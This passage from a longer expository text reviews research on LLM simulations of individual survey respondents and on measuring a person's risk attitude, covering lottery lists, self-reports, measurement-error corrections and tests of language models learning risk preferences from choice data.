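Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or accept an algorithm's hiring decisions. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier responses and had it answer for that person. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulations, which measures whether people who give higher answers also have simulations that give higher answers.

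| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

After allowing for chance, simulations given the full history were no more accurate than those given 14 demographic facts. The full history did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 means the simulations account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't solve the problem, and the best correlation from any version was 0.23.

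### Average accuracy and telling people apart

A simulation can have high accuracy but low correlation because most people give similar answers. Suppose six people rate from 1 to 7 how comfortable they would be putting their savings into shares. Four say 5, Eve says 3 and Finn says 7. One simulation predicts 5 for everyone. Another predicts one point below each person's actual answer, so it gets the differences between people exactly right.

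| | Own rating | Common answer | One point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Eve | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Finn | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| *Average accuracy* | – | 89% | 83% |
| *Correlation* | – | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that relied on the more accurate simulation would choose the same investments for Eve and Finn. (The correlation of a constant prediction is strictly undefined, but Peng and colleagues count it as zero.)

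The real simulations had a similar fault. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers. For one outcome, how much people felt they lacked control, the full history raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

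Inconsistent answers can't explain a correlation as low as 0.20. If $\rho$ is the reliability of people's answers, even a perfect simulation can reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{\rho}$ with one set of them. For that limit to be 0.20, reliability would have to be 0.04, which would mean that almost none of the differences between people would persist on a retest.

Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 study of 1,000 people correlated answers across questions separately for each participant, which can give a high figure even if the simulations don't distinguish between participants. If most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, a simulation that gives everyone the same personality will get the order right. The newer personality results seem to reflect this. Simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' traits, but their average error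 was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the average for everyone. With interviews and surveys the error fell to 0.47, so these simulations captured some of what distinguishes individuals.

Park and colleagues found other evidence of this. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation on 75% of survey questions and with the actual person on 61%. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%.

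These simulations most likely did so much better than those in the 19 new studies because the questions were closer to the information the model had read. The researchers estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The survey answers come from the same questionnaire as the test questions. A person's views on one moral issue are a good guide to their views on a related one, but a much weaker guide to how they will react to an unfamiliar experiment.

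### Comparisons with demographics in 2026

Two follow-ups used surveys that researchers had designed for other purposes. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 members of a German household panel and tested the simulations on 183 held-back questions. With demographics alone, Qwen 3 reached 71.7% accuracy and a correlation across people of 0.30. With up to 728 further answers, these rose to 76.7% and 0.59.

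This correlation is three times as high as the one in the 19 new studies, but only about seven of the 183 questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Most of the others were about topics like migration, housing, work and income. The researchers split the questions at random, so a model could often infer one fact about a household from several related facts. The result shows that a long history helps a model distinguish people's circumstances, which may be useful to an assistant, but it is weak evidence about their attitudes.

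Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, ran a harder test with a Dutch panel. They gave models 500 people's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023, then had the models predict the same people's 2023 answers to the panel's regular questions on subjects such as health, politics and personality. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1% when it also had a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. Adding the survey history to the background facts therefore improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

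The simulations did best on questions that most people answered alike. They did worst for respondents with unusual patterns of answers, who stand to gain most from a personal model.

None of the headline results above separates choices about risk from other choices. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) come closest in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*. They rewrote the survey histories of 100 Twin-2K-500 participants as profiles with separate parts for background, ways of deciding, and preferences. The preferences part covered attitudes to risk along with budgets, patience and the prices people said they would pay.

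Adding the preferences improved predictions of buying decisions by 3.4 points with one small model and 2.6 with another. It made no clear difference to predictions in the judgement experiments. These include a choice between lotteries, but the judgement score combines 80 items, so an improvement on the lottery item alone would hardly show. The gain in predicting buying decisions probably came more from the information about budgets and prices than from the information about risk, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

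### Repetition, rewording, transfer and real money

These studies retested participants, which most comparisons of chatbot answers don't do, and they are large enough to give precise averages. Park and colleagues also scored their simulations against the answers participants gave two weeks later. The methods ranked in the same order, so the advantage of interviews and surveys doesn't depend on quirks of the first session. But two weeks is a short time for testing whether an attitude lasts. The Dutch study covers a longer gap, but its models predicted answers to different questions, so it can't separate changes in people's views from the difficulty of the new subject.

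People choosing between chatbot answers may be swayed by length or format, which isn't a concern when they choose between "agree" and "disagree" on a survey. Wording can still affect their choice. Twin-2K-500 includes a well-known experiment that presents the same outcomes as either gains or losses, but each participant saw the same version both times. The data can therefore show that wording shifts the average answer, but not which people would have answered differently with the other wording.

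The 19 new studies are the hardest test of transfer that any method described so far has faced, because the same people answered new questions about many areas of life. The simulations mostly failed it. The simulated respondents also strongly preferred default options in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed to produce the same effect. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic result was in the models' training data. This is a reason to be cautious about the original 17 tasks, because nearly all of them are well-known experiments.

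The economic games are the only part of this work where participants' choices clearly had consequences for them, and the simulations predicted those choices no better than the same guess for everyone would have.

Twin-2K-500 provides less evidence about attitudes to risk than its size suggests. Toubia and colleagues asked the seven questions that measure risk and loss aversion only once, and gave the answers to the models as background. The lottery question they held back and repeated gave each person a single choice between two options at fixed odds. Even if a simulation predicted that choice correctly in both sessions, this would not show whether the person would choose the same way if the odds changed.

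## Lotteries and the general risk question as measures of one person's risk attitude

Economists often ask for a series of lottery choices in which the odds change step by step, and note where the person switches, rather than asking for a single choice like the one in Twin-2K-500. Psychologists more often ask people directly how willing they are to take risks. Both methods give each person a number, but the two numbers agree poorly.

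### From a switch to a number

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, designed a widely used series of ten choices. Each is between option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from one choice to the next. Afterwards the experimenter picks one of the ten choices at random and pays out the option the participant chose.

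| Line | Chance of higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | *r* of a person who is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
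| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | – |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks A on the first four lines and B from line 5. A more cautious person stays with A longer. On line 10, B pays $3.85 for certain, so everyone should have switched by then.

The last column assumes constant relative risk aversion, under which $x$ dollars have a utility of

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

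If $r$ is 0, every extra dollar is worth the same. If $r$ is positive, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, which makes the $3.85 prize less attractive and the risk of getting only $0.10 more serious. A negative $r$ describes someone who seeks risk. A person is indifferent on line 6 if the probability-weighted utilities of A and B are equal:

$$0.6\cdot 2^{1-r}+0.4\cdot 1.6^{1-r}=0.6\cdot 3.85^{1-r}+0.4\cdot 0.1^{1-r}$$

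The solution has to be found by trying values of $r$. At $r = 0$, the right side is larger (2.35 to 1.84), so the person prefers B. At $r = 0.68$, the left side is larger (1.21 to 1.12), so the person prefers A. At $r = 0.41$, the two sides are nearly equal (1.431 and 1.432), so the solution is approximately 0.41.

The list shows only which two lines a person switches between, so it gives a range for $r$. Someone who picks A up to line 6 and B from line 7 has an $r$ between 0.41 and 0.68. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth as much as $31 for sure to a person with an $r$ of 0.41, but only $11 to a person with an $r$ of 0.68. An assistant acting for a user in this range could not tell from the list whether to sell the coin toss for $20.

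Some answers fit no value of $r$. On the first list, 28 of 212 participants went back from B to A after switching. Holt and Laury therefore measure caution by counting A choices, which averaged about 5.2. But a participant who chose at random would pick A five times on average, and so would look slightly cautious, like a typical participant. According to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), random choices in most other tasks tend to look like risk seeking. Someone who answers carelessly could therefore seem cautious in one task and risk seeking in another.

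### Hypothetical and real stakes

Under constant relative risk aversion, making every prize 20 times larger increases both sides of the equation by the same factor, so people should switch on the same line as before. Holt and Laury tested this by multiplying the prizes by 20, 50 and 90, first as a hypothetical question and then for cash. At the highest stakes, A paid $180 or $144 and B paid $346.50 or $9. The table gives the average number of safe choices by people who answered both the hypothetical and cash versions.

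| Stakes | People | Original prizes, real | Larger prizes, hypothetical | Larger prizes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 20 | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| × 50 | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| × 90 | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

The prediction held for hypothetical money but not for real money. Of the 93 people who chose at 20 times the stakes, 44 made more safe choices for real money than for hypothetical money, 42 made the same number and 7 made fewer. At the highest stakes, six of the 18 participants picked A on every line where B might pay only $9.

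Everyone in this experiment saw the small prizes before the large ones, so some of the extra caution might have come from the order. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this with 178 students. The average $r$ was 0.37 at the original stakes. At ten times those stakes, it was 0.74 for students who had already done the small-prize list, but 0.57 for students who had not. A little over half of the apparent effect therefore came from the size of the prizes.

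Holt and Laury then ran new sessions in which each person saw only one list. Raising the prizes 20-fold increased the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 for cash, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 for hypothetical money. The order of the lists therefore does not explain the difference between real and hypothetical stakes.

To describe caution that grows with the stakes, Holt and Laury added a second number, $a$, to the utility function in their original paper. Relative risk aversion is then

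$$r+a(1-r)\,x^{1-r}$$

Their estimates for participants as a group were 0.269 for $r$ and 0.029 for $a$, which give a relative risk aversion of 0.30 at $2 and 1.21 at $180. The increase is probably too steep, because the estimates come from the sessions with the order problem. Even so, an assistant that inferred one value of $r$ from small purchases and used it to invest a pension would probably take more risk than its user wanted.

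People are more cautious on average when the money is real, but hypothetical questions could still rank them correctly, since everyone might switch one line later for cash. However, a ranking is useful only if other measures produce much the same one.

### Six paid tasks for the same people

*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared the rankings from six paid tasks completed by 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Four of the tasks were the Holt–Laury list, a longer set of price lists, lotteries that adapted to participants' earlier choices, and gambles shown as grids of marbles. In a card task, participants turned over cards to win money until they chose to stop or hit a losing card. In a balloon task, they earned money for each pump but got nothing if the balloon burst.

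The share of people classified as risk seeking ranged from 0% in the balloon task to 79% in the card task. Only 13% of participants were classified the same way in all six tasks. When the researchers shuffled the participants within each task, so that any agreement was due to chance, the figure was still 9%.

The rankings did little better. The 15 correlations between pairs of tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.34, with a median of 0.14 (the paper's text gives 0.11). If scores follow a bell curve and two measures have a correlation of $\rho$, a person who is above the median on one is also above it on the other with probability

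$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.06 gives 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 0.34 gives 61%. The highest correlation was between the Holt–Laury list and the longer price lists, which involve almost the same kind of choice.

Pedroni and colleagues tested whether people are consistent in something that a count of risky choices could miss, such as how much they mind losing. For three tasks, they fitted cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people can weigh losses differently from gains and treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The typical participant counted a loss as 1.4 to 1.6 times as important as an equal gain in the two lottery tasks, but only 0.43 times as important in the card task. The estimates for individuals were almost unrelated from task to task. Differences in numeracy did not explain the disagreement between tasks.

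### Retests and a general risk factor

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) analysed a wider set of 39 measures from the same 1,507 people, so its task results are not an independent check. Twenty-two measures were self-reports of willingness to take risks or related traits, such as impulsivity. Nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them paid. The other eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking or gambling. Six months later, 109 participants repeated the whole set.

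| Kind of measure | Average correlation with others of its kind | Average retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported willingness | 0.20 (0.18 to 0.21) | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.23) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.77) |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.63) |

The brackets give Bayesian intervals for the averages. By the formula above, someone above the median on a typical self-report has a 74% chance of being above it again six months later, compared with 65% for a typical task. Someone's result on a task barely predicts their self-reports, since the average correlation between the two was 0.06 (0.05 to 0.06). Self-reports predicted the frequency of risky activities better than tasks did, with correlations of 0.13 (0.12 to 0.15) and 0.03 (0.03 to 0.04) respectively.

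Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, much as psychologists look for general intelligence behind scores on different mental tests. In their model, a person's score on measure $j$ is

$$x_j=\lambda_jR+\gamma_jF+e_j$$

Here $R$ is the person's general willingness to take risks, $F$ is a narrower tendency shared by a few measures, such as those about health or investing, and $e_j$ is the remainder. The model accounted for 31% of the variation in all the measures, and $R$ made up 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. $R$ was also very stable, with a retest correlation of 0.85. Someone above the median on $R$ would have an 82% chance of being above it on a retest.

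$R$ is general across areas of life but not across ways of measuring risk attitudes, because it accounted for little or none of the variation in the tasks. When the researchers set a stricter standard for including a measure, 13 of the 39 measures passed, none of them tasks.

A retest of 109 young adults is a small basis for general conclusions. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures from 57 samples, with 579,114 respondents, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They too found that self-reports were more stable than behavioural tasks, although the size of the difference depended on the area of life and on people's age. Agreement between measures was again low, so the pattern in Basel and Berlin was not unique to that sample.

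Some tasks are more reliable than average. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability and stability over time for two choice tasks that estimate risk aversion along with other traits. The results matched what people said about their financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other important areas of life. An assistant could perhaps use such a task to learn how its user invests, but not how that user would weigh the side effects of a drug.

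### One question, from 0 to 10

The best-known self-report is a single question in a German household survey, which asks people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) studied the answers of about 22,000 people. Women and older people reported less willingness, while taller people and those with better-educated parents reported more.

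The survey also asked about particular areas of life, such as driving, money and health. Answers for different areas had correlations of about 0.5, and one underlying component explained about 60% of the variation between people. These two results are close to being the same result. If $k$ questions all correlate at $\rho$, the largest component explains a share of

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

Five questions that correlate at 0.5 give exactly 60%, so the second figure adds little evidence of a single trait. By the earlier formula, a person above the median in one area has a 67% chance of being above it in another. An assistant that predicted from a user's bold driving that she was also bold with money would be wrong about a third of the time.

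To find out whether the answers reflected behaviour, the researchers visited another 450 people at home and offered them lotteries for real money. An early version of *Individual risk attitudes* reports that the general risk question predicted these people's choices well. According to the abstract of a later version, the question was also the best all-round predictor of risky behaviour in a comparison that included holding shares, choice of occupation and smoking.

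This can be consistent with the average correlation of 0.06 between self-reports and tasks, because in a sample of 450 even a correlation of 0.1 would be statistically significant. A question can predict lottery choices reliably across a population and still be a poor guide to any one person's choice. The studies also differ. The German survey covered adults of all ages, whereas Frey and colleagues studied people under 37 and removed the effects of age and sex, which are both related to risk-taking.

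An assistant can calculate little from a self-report, even a stable one. Pedroni and colleagues note that financial firms usually measure clients' risk preferences by asking, which is quick and cheap but yields only an ordering. A client who answers 7 is probably more willing to take risks than one who answers 4, but an assistant can't tell from either answer whether the client would give up a certain $100 for a 60% chance of $200. The Holt–Laury list gives a number that applies to new odds, but that number may change when the person repeats the list or does another task.

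### Do self-reports agree because they look alike?

A person who avoids the ends of every scale, or likes to appear daring, will give similar answers to similar questions whatever their attitude to risk. The German questions about different areas of life share a scale and much of their wording, and their answers correlate at about 0.5. The 22 self-reports in Basel and Berlin came from five questionnaires and had an average correlation of 0.20. The shared format probably explains some of this difference, but other causes must contribute too, because several of the 22 scales measure impulsivity or thrill-seeking rather than risk-taking, and the German figure includes differences due to age and sex.

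Frey and colleagues consider whether the self-reports agreed because participants answered them in one block. They argue that participants also did the behavioural tasks in one block, yet those hardly agreed, and that question order could not explain stability over six months. Neither point rules out an effect of format. Pumping a balloon and choosing between lotteries have very different formats, so their poor agreement does not show what a shared format would do. The two tasks with similar formats, the price lists, agreed best. A habit of answering in a certain way can also last six months as easily as an attitude can.

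Reports by other people are better evidence, because a friend doesn't share the participant's way of filling in questionnaires. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with other people's reports, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. Impulsivity is related to risk preference but distinct from it. Still, the result makes it unlikely that self-reports of this kind agree only because they share a format. The link between the German question and paid lotteries also supports this conclusion. A useful further test would ask the same people about risk in several formats on different days, and compare agreement within and across formats.

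### Preferences built on the spot, or noisy measurement

Pedroni and colleagues conclude that people probably construct a risk preference in response to each task, much as they do in preference reversals, rather than having a fixed one that every task reveals. A balloon that might burst at the next pump and a table of percentages draw attention to different things, and people may use different strategies for each. Across the three tasks for which the researchers compared models of choice, only 17% of participants fitted the same model every time.

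Holt and Laury describe an older finding that supports this view. People ask so much when selling a lottery that they seem to seek risk, but offer so little when buying one that they seem to avoid it. Random mistakes would not produce a consistent gap between the two prices.

The other explanation is that people have a stable attitude, but each task measures it badly. Two noisy measures of the same attitude can have a low correlation even if the attitude never changes. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed a correction for this noise and applied it to repeated, paid surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. The results of three classic experiments changed substantially after the correction.

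Their approach relies on measuring each attitude twice. Let $X_a$ and $X_b$ be a person's results on two versions of one task, and $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ their results on two versions of another. If the errors are independent, they cancel out on average when we compare the two versions, and only the underlying attitude makes the results move together. The correlation between the attitudes themselves is then

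$$\rho_{\text{true}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{cov}(X_a,X_b)\,\operatorname{cov}(Y_a,Y_b)}}$$

where $\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)$ is the average covariance between a result on one task and a result on the other. Suppose all results have a variance of 1. If two versions of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, and results on different tasks have a correlation of 0.2, the corrected correlation is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Gillen and colleagues get a similar correction in regressions by letting each version of a measure stand in for the error-free part of the other, then swapping them round and combining the results.

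The Basel and Berlin averages allow a rough estimate of the effect of such a correction. The average correlation between tasks was 0.08 and the average retest correlation was 0.46, so the corrected correlation would be about 0.08/0.46, or 0.17. Noise alone could explain the disagreement only if the retest correlation were as low as 0.08. But if the two price-list tasks were as reliable as the average task, their correlation of 0.34 would become 0.74, so noise could account for much of the disagreement between them.

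These estimates treat any real change in a person over six months as error. The participants did the tasks on the same day, so the right correction is probably smaller. But the tasks differ widely, which the averages don't show. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair separately, the correlations rose, some of them implausibly far because the tasks were so unreliable, but the gap between tasks and self-reports remained. Pedroni and colleagues found much the same pattern after their own correction for error.

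If several lottery tasks each measured the same stable attitude plus independent noise, combining them would cancel some of the noise and give a more stable score than the separate tasks do. Frey and colleagues found one factor that several lottery tasks shared, but its retest correlation over six months was not much higher than those of the individual tasks. This suggests that noise within each task does not fully explain the instability, and that people may approach lotteries in general differently from one occasion to the next.

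For a developer who wants to model one user, even a successful correction has a limit. It estimates how closely two attitudes are related across a population, and leaves each person's own score as noisy as before. Improving that score requires more measurements of the same person. If the errors were independent, averaging $k$ sessions of a task with a retest correlation of $\rho$ would give a score with a reliability of

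$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Five sessions would raise a $\rho$ of 0.46 to 0.81. The person would have to do the same task on five separate occasions, and the result might still not predict what they do in another task.

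## Learning risk aversion from choices when the true answer is known

When a model misjudges a real person's attitude to risk, it is hard to tell whether the model learned badly or the person chose inconsistently. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, avoid this difficulty by simulating users whose preferences they set. A language model is given some of a simulated user's choices and recommends choices for new problems. The researchers then compare these recommendations with the choices that are best under the user's preferences.

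### Risk aversion and disappointment aversion

In each problem, the user has $100 to spend on two assets. One of them, picked at random with equal odds, pays $1 per unit, and the other pays nothing. Buying the same number of units of both guarantees the payoff. Buying more of the cheaper asset raises the average payoff but makes the result depend on luck.

Two numbers describe each user. Risk aversion, $r$, is the measure used with the Holt–Laury list, and a higher $r$ means that the value of extra dollars falls faster. Disappointment aversion, $b$, comes from a 1991 theory by the economist Faruk Gul and gives extra weight to the worse outcome:

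$$U=\frac{u(\text{better})+(1+b)\,u(\text{worse})}{2+b}$$

If $b$ is 0, both outcomes count equally. If $b$ is 1, the worse outcome counts twice as much as the better one. A negative $b$ describes an "elation seeker", who gives more weight to the better outcome.

At the user's best allocation, the last dollar spent on each asset adds the same amount of utility. Let $k$ be the price of the dearer asset divided by the price of the cheaper one. The user then holds the two assets in the ratio

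$$\frac{x_{\text{cheap}}}{x_{\text{dear}}}=\left(\frac{k}{1+b}\right)^{1/r}$$

or in equal amounts if $k$ is below $1+b$. A disappointment-averse user therefore ignores small price differences and plays it completely safe, while a user who is only risk averse always buys at least slightly more of the cheaper asset.

One choice cannot determine both $r$ and $b$. The table shows the ratio of holdings for two users, one with $r = 2$ and no disappointment aversion, the other with $r = 1$ and $b = 0.414$.

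| Price ratio $k$ | $r=2$, $b=0$ | $r=1$, $b=0.414$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

At a price ratio of 2, the two users make the same choice, so more choices at that ratio would not distinguish them, just as more examples would not help when the cautious answers were always longer. At a ratio of 4, with prices of $2 and $8, their choices differ: the first user would buy a payoff of either $16.67 or $8.33, depending on the outcome, and the second a payoff of either $20.71 or $7.32.

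Two choices at different price ratios would be enough if the user never made mistakes and held unequal amounts both times. Real users do make mistakes. At a price ratio of 2.2, the two users' holdings would be 1.48 and 1.56, so a 5% error could make one user look like the other. A short history of choices may not distinguish the two attitudes well unless it includes a wide range of prices.

### Three language models as advisers

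Kim and colleagues simulated users with an $r$ between 0.2 and 0.95 and a $b$ between −0.9 and 0.9. These ranges include the median participant in an earlier experiment with real people, who had an $r$ of 0.45 and a $b$ of 0.12. The prices ranged from 1 to 10, and the simulated users always chose perfectly.

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 a table of 1, 5, 25 or 125 of a user's choices. They told the model to act as a recommendation system for customers, but did not mention either number or the theory behind them. The model then recommended allocations for 25 new pairs of prices. They repeated this 30 times for each user and table.

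They measured how far each recommendation was from the user's best allocation and how much utility the user would lose by following the recommendation. They also estimated the $r$ and $b$ of a person who would choose what the model recommended, to find out which attitude the model had learned.

For a user close to the median, GPT-5's recommendations were on average less than 5% away from the best allocation after five choices, and seeing 125 choices did not improve them further. The estimated $r$ moved towards the true value as the number of choices grew, but the estimated $b$ stayed at zero, although the true value was 0.1. Recommendations can therefore be close to right for one user even if the model has missed part of that user's attitude.

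The table compares results for 125 choices with results for five. The last row gives results for support vector regression, a standard machine-learning method that here learns to predict a user's purchases from prices.

| Model | Recommendations | Recovery of $r$ | Recovery of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Little change, except for extreme elation seekers | Better when $r$ was 0.70 or 0.95, often worse when it was 0.20 | Little change, except when $b$ was 0.9 |
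| Gemini 2.5 | Mostly unchanged or worse, but better when $b$ was 0.9 | Weakest when $b$ was near 0 | Better when $b$ was high |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Better for most users | Better for most users | Better for most users |
| Support vector regression | Better for all users | Better for nearly all users | Better for most users |

The regression and two other simple methods improved with more data across almost the whole range, so the choices did contain the information that GPT-5 and Gemini failed to use. For some elation seekers, however, the data were the problem. One with a $b$ of −0.9 and an $r$ of 0.2 holds at least 100,000 times as much of the cheaper asset as of the more expensive one. With an $r$ of 0.45, the ratio is still at least 167. Both users put practically all their money into the cheaper asset every time, and the regression's estimate of $b$ for them got worse with more data,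 by a factor of up to 11.

These comparisons show which models improved, not which gave the best advice. A model that does well after five choices has little room to improve, while one that starts badly can improve a lot and still end up behind. Claude's broad improvement shows that a language model can learn both attitudes from a list of choices, but it does not by itself show that Claude's final recommendations were better than GPT-5's for a typical user.

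### How GPT-5's recommendations went wrong

When GPT-5 had only one choice to learn from, it sometimes copied that choice. One simulated user had put nearly all the money into asset A when A cost $1.94 and B cost $6.77. GPT-5 then recommended putting nearly everything into A in new problems, even when A was much more expensive than B. No sensible person would want this, because the same money spent on B would pay more with the same odds. GPT-5 had apparently learned to buy A, when the user's rule was to buy the cheaper asset. The mistake disappeared after five choices.

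More data made the recommendations worse for another user, whose $r$ was 0.2 and $b$ was 0.1. This user minds risk very little and, when one asset costs twice as much as the other, holds about 20 times as much of the cheaper one. After 125 choices, GPT-5 recommended roughly equal amounts of both across a wide range of prices, as if the user could not accept any risk.

The estimates of $r$ and $b$ can be misleading. For a mild elation seeker, GPT-5 correctly learned from five choices to put nearly everything into the cheaper asset, but the fitted $b$ was positive, which would describe someone averse to disappointment. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reporting both the quality of the recommendations and the estimated parameters.

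The margins of error cover only the randomness in the language model's answers, because each user had a single fixed history. A different set of prices might have produced different results. The users also never made mistakes or changed their minds, so the experiment tests the model on the easiest version of the task.

The experiment also doesn't show how a user would respond to other odds, since every problem used a 50% chance. Kate, who booked the mediocre restaurant, squared the probability of the better outcome, so that 50% counted as 25%. A disappointment-averse person with a $b$ of 2 also gives the better outcome a weight of 25%, so the two theories predict the same choices in every problem with 50% odds. If the better outcome had a 10% chance, though, Kate would give it a weight of 1% and the other person would give it 3.6%. An assistant that learned only from problems with 50% odds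 would have to guess which theory describes its user before advising on a lottery ticket or a rare side effect.

### When more risk aversion predicts fewer safe choices

To model a user who makes mistakes, researchers usually add noise. A common approach calculates the expected utility of each option and applies the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(U_{\text{safe}}-U_{\text{risky}})}}$$

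Here $\beta$ again stands for the user's consistency. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that the formula can fail badly when used to estimate $r$. Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the difference in utility between two options can shrink towards zero as risk aversion grows, so that the choices no longer identify the person's attitude to risk.

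Suppose a user can take $50 for sure or toss a coin for $100 or $20. The table gives the sure amount the user would value as much as the coin toss, followed by two predictions of the chance that the user takes the $50. The prediction in the third column uses the formula above with a $\beta$ of 20. The one in the last column is based on sure amounts in dollars instead of utilities, with a $\beta$ of 0.2 per dollar.

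| $r$ | Value of the coin toss | Chance of safe choice, noise in utility | Chance of safe choice, noise in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $52.36 | 0.1% | 38% |
| 0.66 | $49.86 | 55% | 51% |
| 1 | $44.72 | 90% | 74% |
| 2 | $33.33 | 55% | 97% |
| 3 | $27.74 | 50% | 99% |

Someone with an $r$ of 3 would accept $28 in place of the coin toss, so taking $50 should be an easy decision. With noise in utility, however, the formula predicts that this person chooses at random. The utility of each option is the average of $-1/(2x^2)$ over its possible payoffs $x$. For sums of this size, both utilities are close to zero, and the noise is much larger than the difference between them.

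A user who takes the $50 in 55% of cases could therefore have an $r$ of 0.66, which is close to indifference, or of 2, which is a strong preference for safety. If $\beta$ stays at 20, the predicted chance of a safe choice peaks at about 91%, when $r$ is about 0.9. A user who always takes the $50 is as cautious as possible, but the best fit for that user is therefore only moderately cautious.

Reward models use the same formula, with scores in place of utilities. The reward-feature model avoids the problem because its scores are weighted sums, so a larger weight on caution always raises the predicted chance of choosing the more cautious answer. But if a developer replaced that weight with $r$ to predict choices at new odds and kept the Bradley–Terry formula, the problem would arise. Because the gap in scores would be small, the system might then predict that its most risk-averse users have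 no strong preference.

Comparing options in dollars solves this problem in the example, because the sure amount worth as much as the coin toss always falls as $r$ rises. Buchanan and Foster instead choose a utility function that is linear in the risk parameter. Varying the options also helps, since a second choice with different sums would usually rule out one of the two values of $r$.

### Imposing a chosen attitude

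An assistant could also be given a user's risk attitude, for example from a lottery experiment, and would then only have to act on it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), a different group from the one behind P-TTT, tested how well language models can do this in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They used six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and six target attitudes, including a risk-seeking one with an $r$ of −5 and a moderately cautious one with an $r$ of 1. For each target, they used a formula to generate choices between pairs of lotteries, with some noise.

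Putting up to 40 of these choices in the prompt did not help the models predict the rest. GPT-5 did much better with five choices, but it is a far larger model and its examples were more informative. Each was an allocation of $100, which shows how much of each asset the user wants, whereas a choice between two lotteries shows only which one the user prefers.

Models fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation, the method that P-RLHF builds on, matched between 85% and 98% of the target's choices. Even the true formula matched only 94% to nearly 100%, because the targets' choices were noisy. The formula matched the fewest choices for the target with an $r$ of 1 and the most for the one with an $r$ of −5. This would be expected if the same noise affects choices more when the options differ less in utility.

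When the models had to choose among four lotteries, their accuracy was 71% to 94%, still well above chance. Wang and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models a questionnaire about five areas of life. Training towards the risk-seeking target changed answers about money more than answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life, so the models had mainly learned a way of handling financial gambles. This may be an advantage for an assistant, because people's attitudes to risk also differ between areas of life.

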